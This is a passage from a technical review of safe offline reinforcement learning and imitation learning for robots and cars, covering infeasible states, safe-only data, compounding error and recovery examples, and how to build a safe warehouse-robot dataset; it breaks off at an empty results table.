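Even with full braking, the car will hit the wall at 4.5 m/s in about 0.7 seconds. It has not touched anything yet, so a filter that removes collisions keeps this state in the data.

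*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such infeasible states get into real datasets. People collecting data with a robot often step in when it is about to hit something. The recording then ends in a state that breaks no rule, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle without the intervention. The early stopping that causes a dataset's length bias therefore also adds infeasible states to it.

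To separate these states from the rest, let h(s) be positive if state s violates the safety constraint, and zero or negative otherwise. The feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy can avoid violations forever:

feasible set = {s : there is a policy with h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t, starting from s}

For the car, this is every combination of distance x and speed v with x ≥ v²/16. At 5 m from the wall, the highest feasible speed is about 8.9 m/s.

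In theory, a learner with a survival instinct can handle infeasible states in its data. If the dataset is safe-only, any policy that enters an infeasible state must eventually leave the data, and the learner penalizes it for that. The penalty passes backward through the value estimates to the last point where the car could still have stopped. If drivers in the log brake there, braking gets the higher value.

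Trimming the data to the feasible set is still better than removing only the collisions. A behavior clone has no penalty to pass backward, so it copies whatever the drivers did, including driving too fast toward the wall. A pessimistic learner does have the penalty, but discounting weakens it. At ten decisions a second, the car crashes about seven steps after it becomes unable to stop, and discounting at 0.99 reduces the penalty by only 7% over that time. A loaded ship might take hundreds of steps to run aground, and discounting over that many steps would remove almost all of the penalty. After trimming, the mistake is missing from the data, so the penalty applies to it immediately.

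The right place to trim also depends on the learner's skill. A learner that brakes at only 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a dataset trimmed for the best driver would still contain states in which this learner is bound to crash. Another drawback of trimming is that it deletes recordings of drivers who braked too late but still reduced the force of the impact. The main difficulty is that the designer has to know which states are infeasible. To work this out, the designer needs to know what counts as a violation and how the car responds to its brakes, and safe-only data can at best provide the second.

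### Specialized algorithms on safe-only data

Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from the data for 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks and trained specialized safety algorithms on the remaining data. Twelve of the tasks are the button, goal and pushing tasks from Li's experiment. In the other five, a simulated animal-like or walking robot has to stay below a speed limit. The researchers counted an agent as safe if its total cost per episode was at most 10.

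Behavior cloning was safe on none of the 17 tasks, and the other five baselines, all specialized algorithms, did little better. CCAC, which makes cautious estimates of future cost, was safe on three tasks. LSPC, which first learns to generate safe actions and then searches among them for rewarding ones, was safe on two. CAPS, which chooses between several candidate actions, and CDT, a decision transformer with a cost limit, were safe on one each. FISOR, which uses separate objectives for feasible and infeasible states, was safe on none.

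FISOR's failure follows from how it estimates danger. It learns a value Q(s, a) for the worst violation that will follow an action, using the rule

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max{h(s), V(s′)}

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the lowest Q available there. A positive value means that the agent cannot avoid a violation. Let h be −1 for a safe state and 1 for an unsafe one. In a safe-only dataset h is always −1, and the solution is then −1 everywhere. The car 5 m from the wall gets the same value as a parked car, and FISOR is free to pursue reward in both.

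When the data includes crashes, by contrast, the same rule gives a value of at least −1 + 2 × γᵏ to a state where a crash is certain k steps later. With γ = 0.99, this value is positive for up to 68 steps before the crash, so the agent can learn from recorded crashes that long stretches of apparently safe driving are dangerous.

FISOR also imitates logged actions, which should keep it near the data, but this wasn't enough to keep it safe. Xue and colleagues examined a task in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle and must not cross a boundary on its left or right. Without unsafe samples, FISOR's danger estimates did not distinguish states near the boundary from the others. The robot pursued reward, drifted away from the recorded states and crossed the boundary many times.

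### Putting the danger back

Xue and colleagues then supplied the missing information with a method called PROCO, which starts from a plain-language description of the danger. In the description for one of the box-pushing tasks, coming within 0.3 m of a hazard or touching a pillar is unsafe. A language model, instructed to be a little more cautious than the description, turns it into a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe.

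PROCO tests the program on 100 real unsafe samples and on the safe data. The program should flag all of the unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times. In the box-pushing task, the first program flagged 2% of the safe data. The second extended the danger zone around hazards to 0.6 m and flagged 40%. Xue and colleagues accepted the third, which used 0.45 m.

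PROCO also trains several neural networks on the safe data to predict the next state after each action. It starts from logged states, simulates slightly randomized actions and keeps the simulated steps that the program labels as unsafe. These artificial violations provide the positive values of h that the dataset lacks. Each simulation is only one step long, because longer simulations accumulate prediction errors and made the agents less safe in the navigation tasks. The cautious labels help by moving the edge of the danger zone closer to the infeasible states, so that a short simulation can reach it.

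Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three of the baselines. The table gives averages over all 17 tasks. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the dataset and 1 is the highest.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks, alone → with PROCO | Total cost per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 70 → 14 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 50 → 7 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 107 → 6 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

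The improvement in safety is large, but so is the loss of reward. On the two button tasks for the car, FISOR with PROCO met the cost limit but achieved almost nothing, with rewards of −0.03 and 0.00. When Xue and colleagues restored all the unsafe data, choosing between FISOR with and without PROCO meant trading safety against reward.

PROCO therefore doesn't show that safe-only data are enough, because its information about danger comes from the verbal description and the 100 unsafe samples. Another experiment suggests that both contribute substantially. When the language model used the description and a simulator but couldn't correct its first program against real data, FISOR with PROCO was safe on 8 of the 17 tasks, with an average cost of about 15. With up to ten corrections, it was safe on 15 tasks.

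This still helps a designer who cannot risk accidents. Li and colleagues argue for one-sided data partly on ethical grounds, since nobody should have to harm patients to teach a medical system what harm is. Describing a danger usually does much less harm than causing it, but the description has to be right. In the walking robot's speed-limit task, a program with a 5% safety margin missed two of the 100 violations, because the data record the robot's speed at the end of each step and it can move faster during the step. The real samples were needed to discover that the final version required a margin of 15%.

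### What unsafe examples teach

The same problem appears in learners that work from camera images. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) trained a robot with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will see after each action, along with the reward and the cost. The policy learns largely from these predictions. The standard dataset had 600 recordings, 200 each from a safe policy, an unsafe policy and a random policy. Cao and colleagues varied this mixture on one of the harder goal-reaching tasks.

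With only safe recordings, the world model predicted zero cost in every state, so the policy did not avoid dangerous areas. It earned high rewards but incurred high costs. With only unsafe recordings, the model generated so many unsafe states that the policy became too cautious to complete its task. Adding random recordings to the safe ones lowered the cost, which Cao and colleagues attribute to smaller errors in the world model. A robot that moves at random also runs into things sometimes, so these recordings probably supplied some of the examples of violations that the safe recordings lacked.

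A world model makes the problem worse because it gives predictions for states far outside the data. A network trained only on examples with zero cost has not learned to predict any other cost for unfamiliar states. The policy therefore learns to treat those states as safe, whereas a pessimistic method would treat them as unsafe.

Work on dead ends, another name for infeasible states, shows more exactly what the unsafe examples contribute. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, give a failure a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, and end the episode at a failure. They assume that actions have predictable results and that a dead end leads to failure within H steps. Under the safest possible policy, the expected discounted cost is then

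- at least γᴴ⁻¹ in a dead end
- exactly 0 in a safe state

For the car, with H = 7 and γ = 0.99, a dead end has a cost of at least 0.94. Safe recordings have a cost of 0, and this wide gap makes it easy to block dangerous actions. A controller lets the agent explore freely but overrides any action whose estimated cost is γᴴ (about 0.93) or more. Zhang and colleagues learn the estimate from both safe and unsafe recordings. If all the recordings were safe, every logged cost would be 0 and the gap would disappear.

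They also explain why the estimate should assume the safest policy instead of the learner's current one. A beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads may conclude that narrow roads are dangerous in themselves, and so never practice on them. An estimate based on the beginner's own driving puts the boundary too far from the real danger.

Unsafe examples also allow a learner to distinguish danger from unfamiliarity. A pessimistic learner trained only on safe data has to treat every unrecorded action as equally bad, whether it leads to a crash or a harmless detour. In states where every recorded action is known to be dangerous, Zhang and colleagues let the agent try an action that isn't in the data, because it may be safe. A learner can make this choice only if it has learned from examples which actions lead to harm.

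### Why the results differ

Li's experiment suggests that ordinary learners can be reasonably safe on filtered data, while Xue's suggests that even specialized ones are not. The two studies share 12 tasks, so we can compare their published results against the same limits. The table converts both to total cost per episode.

| Learner | Study | Average cost | Safe tasks at a limit of 34.29 | Safe tasks at a limit of 10 |
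|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | Li | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| PSPI | Li | 37 | 6 | 0 |
| CAPS | Xue | 38 | 4 | 0 |
| Behavior cloning | Xue | 42 | 5 | 0 |
| LSPC | Xue | 44 | 5 | 1 |
| CCAC | Xue | 82 | 4 | 2 |
| CDT | Xue | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| FISOR | Xue | 118 | 1 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | Xue | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the different cost limits. With a limit of 10, ATAC and PSPI would not have been safe on any of the 12 tasks. With a limit of 34.29, behavior cloning and LSPC would have been safe on five each. The average costs of the first five learners are fairly close, and plain behavior cloning on the filtered data has an average cost within about six units of ATAC's. Long-run pessimism may therefore have added little to the effect of filtering on these tasks.

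The choice of learner explains the remaining differences. FISOR, CDT and CCAC incurred two to three times as much cost as ATAC. All three use recorded costs to learn what to avoid, and those costs are all zero in safe-only data. ATAC and PSPI don't use recorded costs, so deleting the violations only reduces their data coverage.

The comparison is rough because the two groups prepared and filtered their data separately. Li and colleagues also used the simulator to tune the degree of pessimism, whereas Xue and colleagues mostly kept the baselines' default settings, which would favor ATAC and PSPI. Neither paper tests whether the learners and the limits account for the difference. A direct test would be to train ATAC and PSPI on Xue's safe-only datasets, with and without trimming them to the feasible set, and judge the resulting policies against the stricter limit.

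## What happens in situations nobody demonstrated?

A trained agent can reach states that a filter kept out of its training data. No learned policy copies the demonstrator perfectly, and each small error moves the agent slightly off the demonstrated path. It has fewer examples to follow there, so its next error is likely to be larger. Researchers call this compounding error. It complicates attempts to make a system safe by choosing its data, because the most careful demonstrators provide the fewest examples of recovering from mistakes.

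The problem dates back to early work on learned driving. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained a small neural network on 1,200 artificial road images, and it steered a converted van along a 400 m path through a wood at half a meter per second. He hoped to train later versions on camera images recorded while a person drove. He warned that the network would need to see examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

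### How small errors add up

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how bad this can get. Suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is off the road. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner's action at step t differs from the expert's in the states the expert visits, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the drive.

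Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. After a mistake the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, and the data no longer limit what it does. The worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which gives

extra cost ≤ sum over t of εₜ × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × (sum over t of εₜ) = T²ε

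With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total cost over 100 steps can never exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. If each mistake instead adds a cost of 1 and the learner recovers by the next step, the expected cost is only Tε = 1. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what happens after a mistake.

The worst case can occur. An average error of 1% over 100 steps could mean the learner always gets the first step wrong and the other 99 right. If that first mistake puts the car in a ditch, all 100 steps count as failures. If the learner instead has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers from an error, about 37 steps count as failures on average.

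More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. When they trained it only on a human expert's laps, it kept falling off at about the same rate however many laps they added, because the laps were nearly identical. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The learned controller often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of getting away.

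### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows.

1. The expert drives, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives, and the system records the states it reaches, including those that follow from its mistakes.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
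4. The learner adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the full set.
5. The process repeats from step 2. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also make some of the driving decisions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that later policies will never visit.

DAgger instead measures the error rate ε in the states that the learner itself visits. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can always limit this to 5, the bound in the example above is 5 instead of 100. But if the expert cannot recover from some mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

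In the racing game, Ross and colleagues ran DAgger with one lap per round. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes several policies at random, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

A kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle of it. On a real road, the learner's car would have to get into trouble before the expert could say how to get out, and some of the recorded states would be violations. Labeling is also slow, and two 2026 papers on driving, *Rectify, Don't Regret* and *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, reject DAgger for large-scale use because it needs so much manual labeling.

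### Teaching a car to recover

Pomerleau found a way to get recovery examples without anyone driving badly. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he trained the network while a person drove the van. For each camera image, software made 14 more showing how the road would look if the van were up to 1.75 m to the left or right, in steps of 0.25 m, and corrected the driver's steering direction for each shift. After about five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van by itself at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau gave no results for a network trained without the shifted images, so his work is better evidence that the method works than that it is needed.

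Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) measured the need directly in *ChauffeurNet*. They worked at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, and had data from about 60 days of continuous expert driving. Their network received a map-like view from above, with other vehicles drawn as boxes, and produced a path for a separate controller to follow. It didn't have to interpret camera images or operate the pedals, so imitation had a very good chance of succeeding.

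In simulation, a version of the driving model trained only by imitation followed lanes and stopped correctly at signs and red lights. Bansal and colleagues then ran 20 tests in which the car approached a curve away from the lane center and pointing in the wrong direction, and it never recovered. In another 20 tests with a car parked at the roadside, the model hit the parked car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it.

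The researchers first added artificial drift. They took a piece of real driving, moved its midpoint by up to half a meter in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path that led back to the original one. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the network would not learn to drift. With these examples, the car recovered in the half of the tests with lower starting speeds.

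Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. Bansal and colleagues deliberately kept these and penalized the network whenever its predicted position overlapped with another object or left the road. The penalties had little effect at first, and the network still hit the parked car about half the time, because the imitation objective still rewarded it for copying the altered paths, including the crashes. When the researchers switched off the imitation objective for a random half of the training examples, the collision rate fell to 10%, and the car recovered in all 20 drift tests. This version also drove a real car, but it was slightly too aggressive. In two of 20 tests behind a slow vehicle, it tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road.

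Bansal and colleagues also found a less obvious kind of unfamiliar state. The network's input included the car's recent motion, and in the recordings an expert who is about to stop at a sign is already slowing down. A network can therefore learn to brake only when the car is already braking, and such a network will never begin to stop when it drives by itself. The researchers hid the past motion in half of the examples so that the network had to use the sign.

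Accuracy on ordinary recordings did not reveal any of these problems. The pure imitator drove far worse than the final version, yet it predicted the expert's path better on 10,000 held-out examples of expert driving.

Researchers are still working on drift in 2026, but they now rely less on hand-made disturbances. *Rectify, Don't Regret* points out that shifting a car's position can produce states no real car could reach. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation* criticizes ChauffeurNet's collision and off-road penalties as rules of thumb that can produce brittle policies. Newer methods let the model drive in simulation and train it on the states it reaches. Two of them, CAT-K and RoaD, keep the simulated drive close to the expert's path. *Rectify, Don't Regret* lets the model drift freely and then trains it toward the path the human driver took. As with Pomerleau's shifted images, the original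 recording supplies the correction, so nobody has to label the new states.

Other systems depend less on demonstrations. RAD, a 2025 system, trains a driving policy by reinforcement learning in simulated streets reconstructed from recordings. *Lao Siji* (2026) cites RAD and adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot to the same kind of simulation. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), by contrast, deliberately leaves out artificial recovery examples and examines how well its policy copes with deviations in the CARLA driving simulator. Its demonstrations still contain a few accidental returns from unusual states because they begin from randomized positions.

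### When errors stay small and when they explode

The T² bound led many researchers to conclude that behavior cloning is unsuitable for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this conclusion is too strong. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which trains the policy to give the expert's actions the highest possible probability and is already standard in practice. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the expert's policy is among the |Π| policies the learner considers, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's shortfall is at most

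8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of recordings and R is the largest total reward a drive can earn. The length of the drive, H, doesn't appear. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

The proof is about whole drives rather than single steps. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, their drives are identical, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is driving. The learner can therefore reduce this probability using only the expert's recordings. A disagreement loses at most R, so the bound is R times this probability. Longer drives need not make the bound worse, because each recording also contains more examples of the same rule.

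Keeping the shortfall to at most 1 with 95% confidence requires about 8,500 recordings when there are 100 steps and 1,000 candidate policies. The learner would then depart from the expert in roughly 1% of drives. The theorem does not limit how badly those drives can go, so it does not guarantee that they are safe.

The result holds only if the same policy applies at every step, as it does in most neural networks. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, the number of recordings needed again grows with the square of the task's length, and DAgger can still help. The number can also grow this fast if the expert acts partly at random.

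Steering angles and motor forces cause a different problem. A learner can match a choice between left and right exactly, but it can't match a steering angle to every decimal place, so it differs slightly from the expert at almost every step. The result depends on whether these small differences shrink or grow. Suppose a car's distance from the expert's path is multiplied by k at each step, and the learner then adds an error of 1 cm. With k = 0.9, the distance never exceeds 10 cm. With k = 1.05, it would reach 26 m after 100 steps.

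Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, even in systems where disturbances die away quickly, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. In their examples, the learner's error in use is at least 1.05ᴴ times its error on the expert's data, up to a constant, until it reaches a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200 steps.

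The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections keep its own system stable but would make the other unstable. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert. Any policy that imitates well enough will therefore make one of the systems unstable.

The theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from the expert's data and produces a simple policy, meaning one that varies smoothly, depends only on the current state and adds at most a fixed amount of noise. This includes offline reinforcement learning with a correct reward, so pessimism does not avoid the problem. More complicated policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid it. But if the system is unstable, no algorithm using expert data alone can avoid exponential growth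 in the worst case.

These are worst cases, and cloning does better on many tasks. Foster and colleagues cloned an expert for a simulated two-legged walker, which also has continuous actions, and found that the loss of reward, adjusted for task length, did not grow as the task got longer. A designer cannot tell from the recordings alone which kind of task they have.

The result also shows that the usual measure of coverage, the concentrability coefficient, is incomplete. The expert's recordings have a coefficient of 1 for the expert's own policy, the best possible value, and the learner can still fail badly. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary cloning works if the expert's data are spread out enough around the usual path to show what the expert does slightly off course.

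### Recovery examples without violations

A cautious filter tends to remove these examples. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a centered car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m on each side. If Pomerleau's 14 shifted images came from this lane, six would show the car inside it and eight would show it over a line. A filter that removes every violation would keep the six. A filter that also removes images of the car within half a meter of a line would keep only the two with the smallest shift, and the car would have no example of returning from farther out.

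A filter can remove unsafe data and still keep safe recoveries. An infeasible state is one from which a violation can't be avoided, so if actions have predictable results, a recovery that succeeds without a violation never passes through one. A filter that removes only violations and infeasible states therefore keeps every such recovery. Recoveries are lost when the designer adds a wide safety margin, deletes a whole drive because of one bad moment, or ends each recording when a supervisor takes the wheel. In the last case, the supervisor's correction may be the most useful part of the drive.

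A car has to go off course before an operator can record its recovery. If the recording includes the swerve as well as the return, a behavior clone learns both. Pomerleau avoided this by computing the off-center view, so the data contained only the return. The operator can get a similar result by starting the recording with the car already off-center.

Another method is to disturb the expert while they drive. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, add a small random amount to each action before the system carries it out, but record the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the car off course, the expert steers back, and the log contains only the correction. Because the noise has a fixed maximum size, a designer can choose a level that keeps the car well away from danger.

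Adding noise while the expert demonstrates provably prevents the learner's errors from growing exponentially, even in unstable systems, if the system and the expert's policy are smooth and the expert can recover from small disturbances. Unlike DAgger, this method collects its data once and never puts the learner in control. Some demonstrations should be free of noise, because the noise also shifts the expert's path, and training only on noisy demonstrations leaves an error that more data can't remove. On a simulated humanoid, adding noise worked more reliably than DAgger, whose early policies performed so badly that the states they visited were of little use.

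A log of intended actions suits a behavior clone but not a value learner, which also uses the next state. That state resulted from the disturbed action, so pairing it with the intended action teaches the learner the wrong effects for its actions. If the log contains the disturbed action instead, that action becomes part of the data's support, and a pessimistic learner with a bad reward can choose it. The size of the noise therefore determines both how far the expert strays and how far the learner can stray on purpose.

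It also helps to copy only the recoveries that work. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated walking robots with a backup controller that takes over when the robot strays too far from upright. The learner imitates the backup controller's actions only if they prevented a fall. This filter is useful because 8.7% of the interventions on one of the robots ended in a fall. On a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, the complete method led to 21 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning. Some falls still occurred, and the method requires a backup controller that already works.

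### Steering back toward familiar states

Offline learners have their own version of the problem. Pessimism discourages an agent from leaving the data, but gusts of wind, random events and its own errors can carry it out anyway. If the learner rates everything outside the data as equally bad, it has no reason to prefer the way back. Most offline algorithms don't train the policy in such states at all, as Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*. ("OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning outside the data.)

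Their method, SCAS, creates unfamiliar states from familiar ones. It first trains a model M that predicts the next state after each action. It then takes a logged step from s to s′ and adds random noise to s to get a nearby state ŝ. The policy π learns to choose an action in ŝ that leads to s′, where the demonstrator ended up. In full, SCAS trains the policy to maximize the average of

exp(α × (V(s′) − V(s))) × log M(s′ | ŝ, π(ŝ))

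where V is the estimated value of a state. The second factor is larger when the model considers s′ a likely result of the policy's action. The first gives more weight to steps that led to better states, and α controls how much more. With α = 0, the policy learns to return to familiar states without regard to their value.

Mao and colleagues also prove that when the noise is zero, the policy that maximizes this quantity takes only actions found in the data. One training objective can therefore discourage an agent from leaving the recorded states and help it return to them. In the halfcheetah task with mixed medium and expert data, their agent stayed almost entirely within the recorded states, while two common offline algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, often reached unfamiliar states of very low value. Their agent also performed better under disturbances during tests.

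Preferring valuable states helps when the data contain many poor ones, but if the reward is wrong, a positive α steers the agent back toward the wrong part of the data. A designer who trusts the data more than the reward would do better with a small α, although the agent would then sometimes return to a useless state.

SCAS also learns its model M from the same recordings, so M's predictions become less reliable the farther ŝ is from the data. The method can teach a car to correct a half-meter drift if the model still works there, but not to get out of a spin if nothing in the data resembles one.

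### When the road itself changes

So far we have assumed that actions have the same effects in use as in the data. The car from the last section can slow by 8 m/s every second on a dry road. Suppose it is on ice and can slow by only 1 m/s every second. At 10 m/s, it then needs 50 m to stop instead of 6.25 m.

At 10 m/s and 20 m from a wall, the car could stop on the dry road with almost 14 m to spare, and the data contain many drivers who did so. On ice, the highest feasible speed at this distance drops from 17.9 m/s to 6.3 m/s, so the car will hit the wall at 7.7 m/s even with full braking. The state is now infeasible, but the position, the speed and the action of braking are all in the data. A pessimistic learner therefore applies no penalty, and an agent that stays within the data's support has no protection.

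Methods that return the agent to familiar states don't solve this. They would use a model of the dry road to steer and brake the car back to a position and speed that were safe on that road. The corrections may even make things worse. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof uses two systems that are both stable if left alone, yet a policy that damps errors in one can amplify them in the other. Their theorem concerns a learner that doesn't know its environment, but the same mathematics applies when the environment changes after training.

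An agent could watch for a change by comparing each new state with its model's prediction. A tenth of a second of full braking should reduce the speed by 0.8 m/s on a dry road, but only by 0.1 m/s on ice. But driving straight at a steady speed gives the same readings on both surfaces, and so does braking gently enough that the tires don't slip. The prediction fails only when the car needs more grip than the road has, and by then it may be too late.

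Whether ice counts as unfamiliar also depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state is only position and speed, an icy road looks the same as a dry one. If it also includes a measurement of grip, every icy state is outside the dry-road data, and pessimism applies again. But when the whole road is icy, the penalty applies everywhere, so it doesn't favor slowing down.

For that, the car needs examples from icy roads, and these can be safe. A careful driver on this ice might approach the wall at 5 m/s, which leaves room to stop in 12.5 m. Low speed also explains why Pomerleau's early network could handle snow and rain as well as sunshine. It drove at no more than 1.8 m/s, slow enough to stop within about 1.6 m even on this ice. His tests showed that the network could cope with changes in how the road looked, but they hardly covered changes in how the van responded.

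## How can a dataset be built and tested for safety?

Suppose a warehouse wants a robot to carry crates from the shelves to the packing benches, through aisles that people also use. The robot's reward counts crates delivered per hour, and nobody trusts that reward to keep people safe, so the designer tries to make the robot safe through its training data. The designer names the violations, works out the feasible set, records the robot with a person ready to take over, trims the recordings, adds recoveries, trains a strongly pessimistic learner and tests the result. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time. Each step needs some knowledge about safety that the learner cannot get from its data.

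### Naming the violations and the feasible set

Only the warehouse's safety staff and the people who work in the aisles can say what counts as a violation, and their wording matters. Suppose they rule that the robot must never be within half a meter of a person. Every state with a person nearby is infeasible, because someone can always walk up to a parked robot. If the rule forbids only *moving* within half a meter of a person, the robot can comply by stopping. Their list of violations may also be incomplete. If nobody thinks of crates sliding off the robot, no later step will remove that behavior from the data.

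The robot's engineers supply the braking figures for the feasible set. At 2 m/s, an empty robot that can slow by 2 m/s every second stops in one second and travels 1 m. A person walking toward it at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.5 m, so the robot has to start braking when they are at least 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3 m apart. If a heavy load halves its braking, stopping takes two seconds and the distance grows to 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5 m. Both distances are too short if the person runs toward the robot. A designer who uses 3 m for every trip, loaded or empty, will leave infeasible states in the data.

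### Recording with a person in charge

Operators can drive the robot themselves, or watch a partly trained policy and take over when it goes wrong. Watching works only if they take over in time. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised simulated robots that were learning three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. Operators with this habit might react too late when a robot is making good progress on its task but moving quickly toward a person. The participants' corrections were also unreliable. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, by a reference estimate of each action's value. Safety staff should therefore tell operators which distances and speeds call for a takeover.

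An operator who takes over promptly still can't undo every mistake. In *Mulligan* (2026), operators and real robots together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes, so about 20 failed despite constant supervision. Knocking an object off the table, for example, ended the episode. Early recordings for a robot that will work among people should therefore come from a simulator or an empty aisle.

The log should record who was in control at each moment. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which pools data from many robots, labels every frame this way and imitates only what people did during takeovers. It also filters out actions around the switch in control, when operators hesitate or move the controls abruptly. The warehouse's designer can use the same labels to delete the robot's approach toward a person and keep the operator's correction.

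The best place to end a recording is less obvious. In a simulated task in *RaC* (2025), ending the episode right after the intervention gave better results than letting the robot continue. But a pessimistic learner may treat the cut as the edge of the data unless other recordings continue from similar states. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes a suitable rule, which returns control to the robot once its state and next action both resemble the demonstrations. Across seven tasks, this method had a higher average success rate than adding complete demonstrations and needed about 74% less additional recording time.

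The data need complete deliveries as well as corrections, because a warehouse robot trained only to avoid takeovers could stay in its charging bay. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a similar problem in a landing task, where a policy can avoid interventions by staying away from the ground.

### Trimming the data and filling the gaps

Trimming can leave recordings that stop with no safe way to continue, for example if the robot passed too close to a person at a corner on every logged trip. The designer can find such gaps by deleting every step that leads to a state with no logged continuation, and repeating this until no such steps remain. Completed deliveries count as having a continuation. If the procedure removes the whole route to the packing benches, operators need to record new behavior, such as the robot waiting at the corner.

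This check is exact only for a short list of states. Camera images and sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so the designer has to decide how similar two states must be to count as the same. If the standard is too loose, the check may join two recordings that the robot cannot actually switch between.

Operators then add recovery demonstrations, for example by starting the robot close to a shelf and steering it back to the middle of the aisle. They have to know which positions the robot can still recover from.

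The number of demonstrations matters too. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) trained simulated agents that first learned a "safe set", the region in which they could explore, and then improved by acting. An agent that had to go around a block needed at least 125 demonstrations, and one that had to pass through a narrow opening needed 50. A third agent, which controlled its acceleration instead of its speed, failed with every number of demonstrations tested. With too few demonstrations, the agents often missed the goal, and the safe set shrank as training continued. In the block task, the agent came to predict that every move would be unsafe and stayed where it started.

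Quessy and colleagues fixed this by discarding the latest 25 episodes whenever the agent's return was too low. The agent in the block task then needed only 25 demonstrations, and the acceleration-controlled agent learned from 125. However, this rule also deletes any collisions in those episodes. A warehouse that used it should keep the collisions in a separate file so the part of the system that predicts violations can still learn from them.

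The researchers also tested the effect of variety by comparing sets of 200 demonstrations, half of which reached the goal and half of which deliberately broke the constraint. The agent learned faster from a hand-written controller's demonstrations than from more varied ones produced by an agent trained to develop several different behaviors, but the varied ones led to a larger safe set. Deliberate violations are acceptable in a simulator, but a warehouse would have to stage them with dummies.

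### Reshaping data that are mostly unsafe

Trimming can leave too little data if most recordings break the rules. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, call a dataset "tempting" if the policy behind it earns more reward than the best safe policy. They first tried giving safe, rewarding recordings more weight. This worked when the dataset covered every kind of behavior, but a tempting dataset has too few safe recordings for weighting to help. Their method, OASIS, generates new ones:

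1. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into data in small steps, learns from short stretches of the recordings and their total reward and cost.
2. The designer gives it a real starting state and asks for a stretch with low cost and high reward.
3. Other networks work out the action that leads from each generated state to the next, and estimate its reward and cost.
4. An existing safe offline learner trains on the generated data.

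Yao and colleagues tested this on six tasks in which a simulated ball, car or drone runs or circles. The table gives averages over all six, with cost as a multiple of the limit. BCQ-Lag is a version of batch-constrained Q-learning with a cost limit.

| Learner | Tasks within the limit | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
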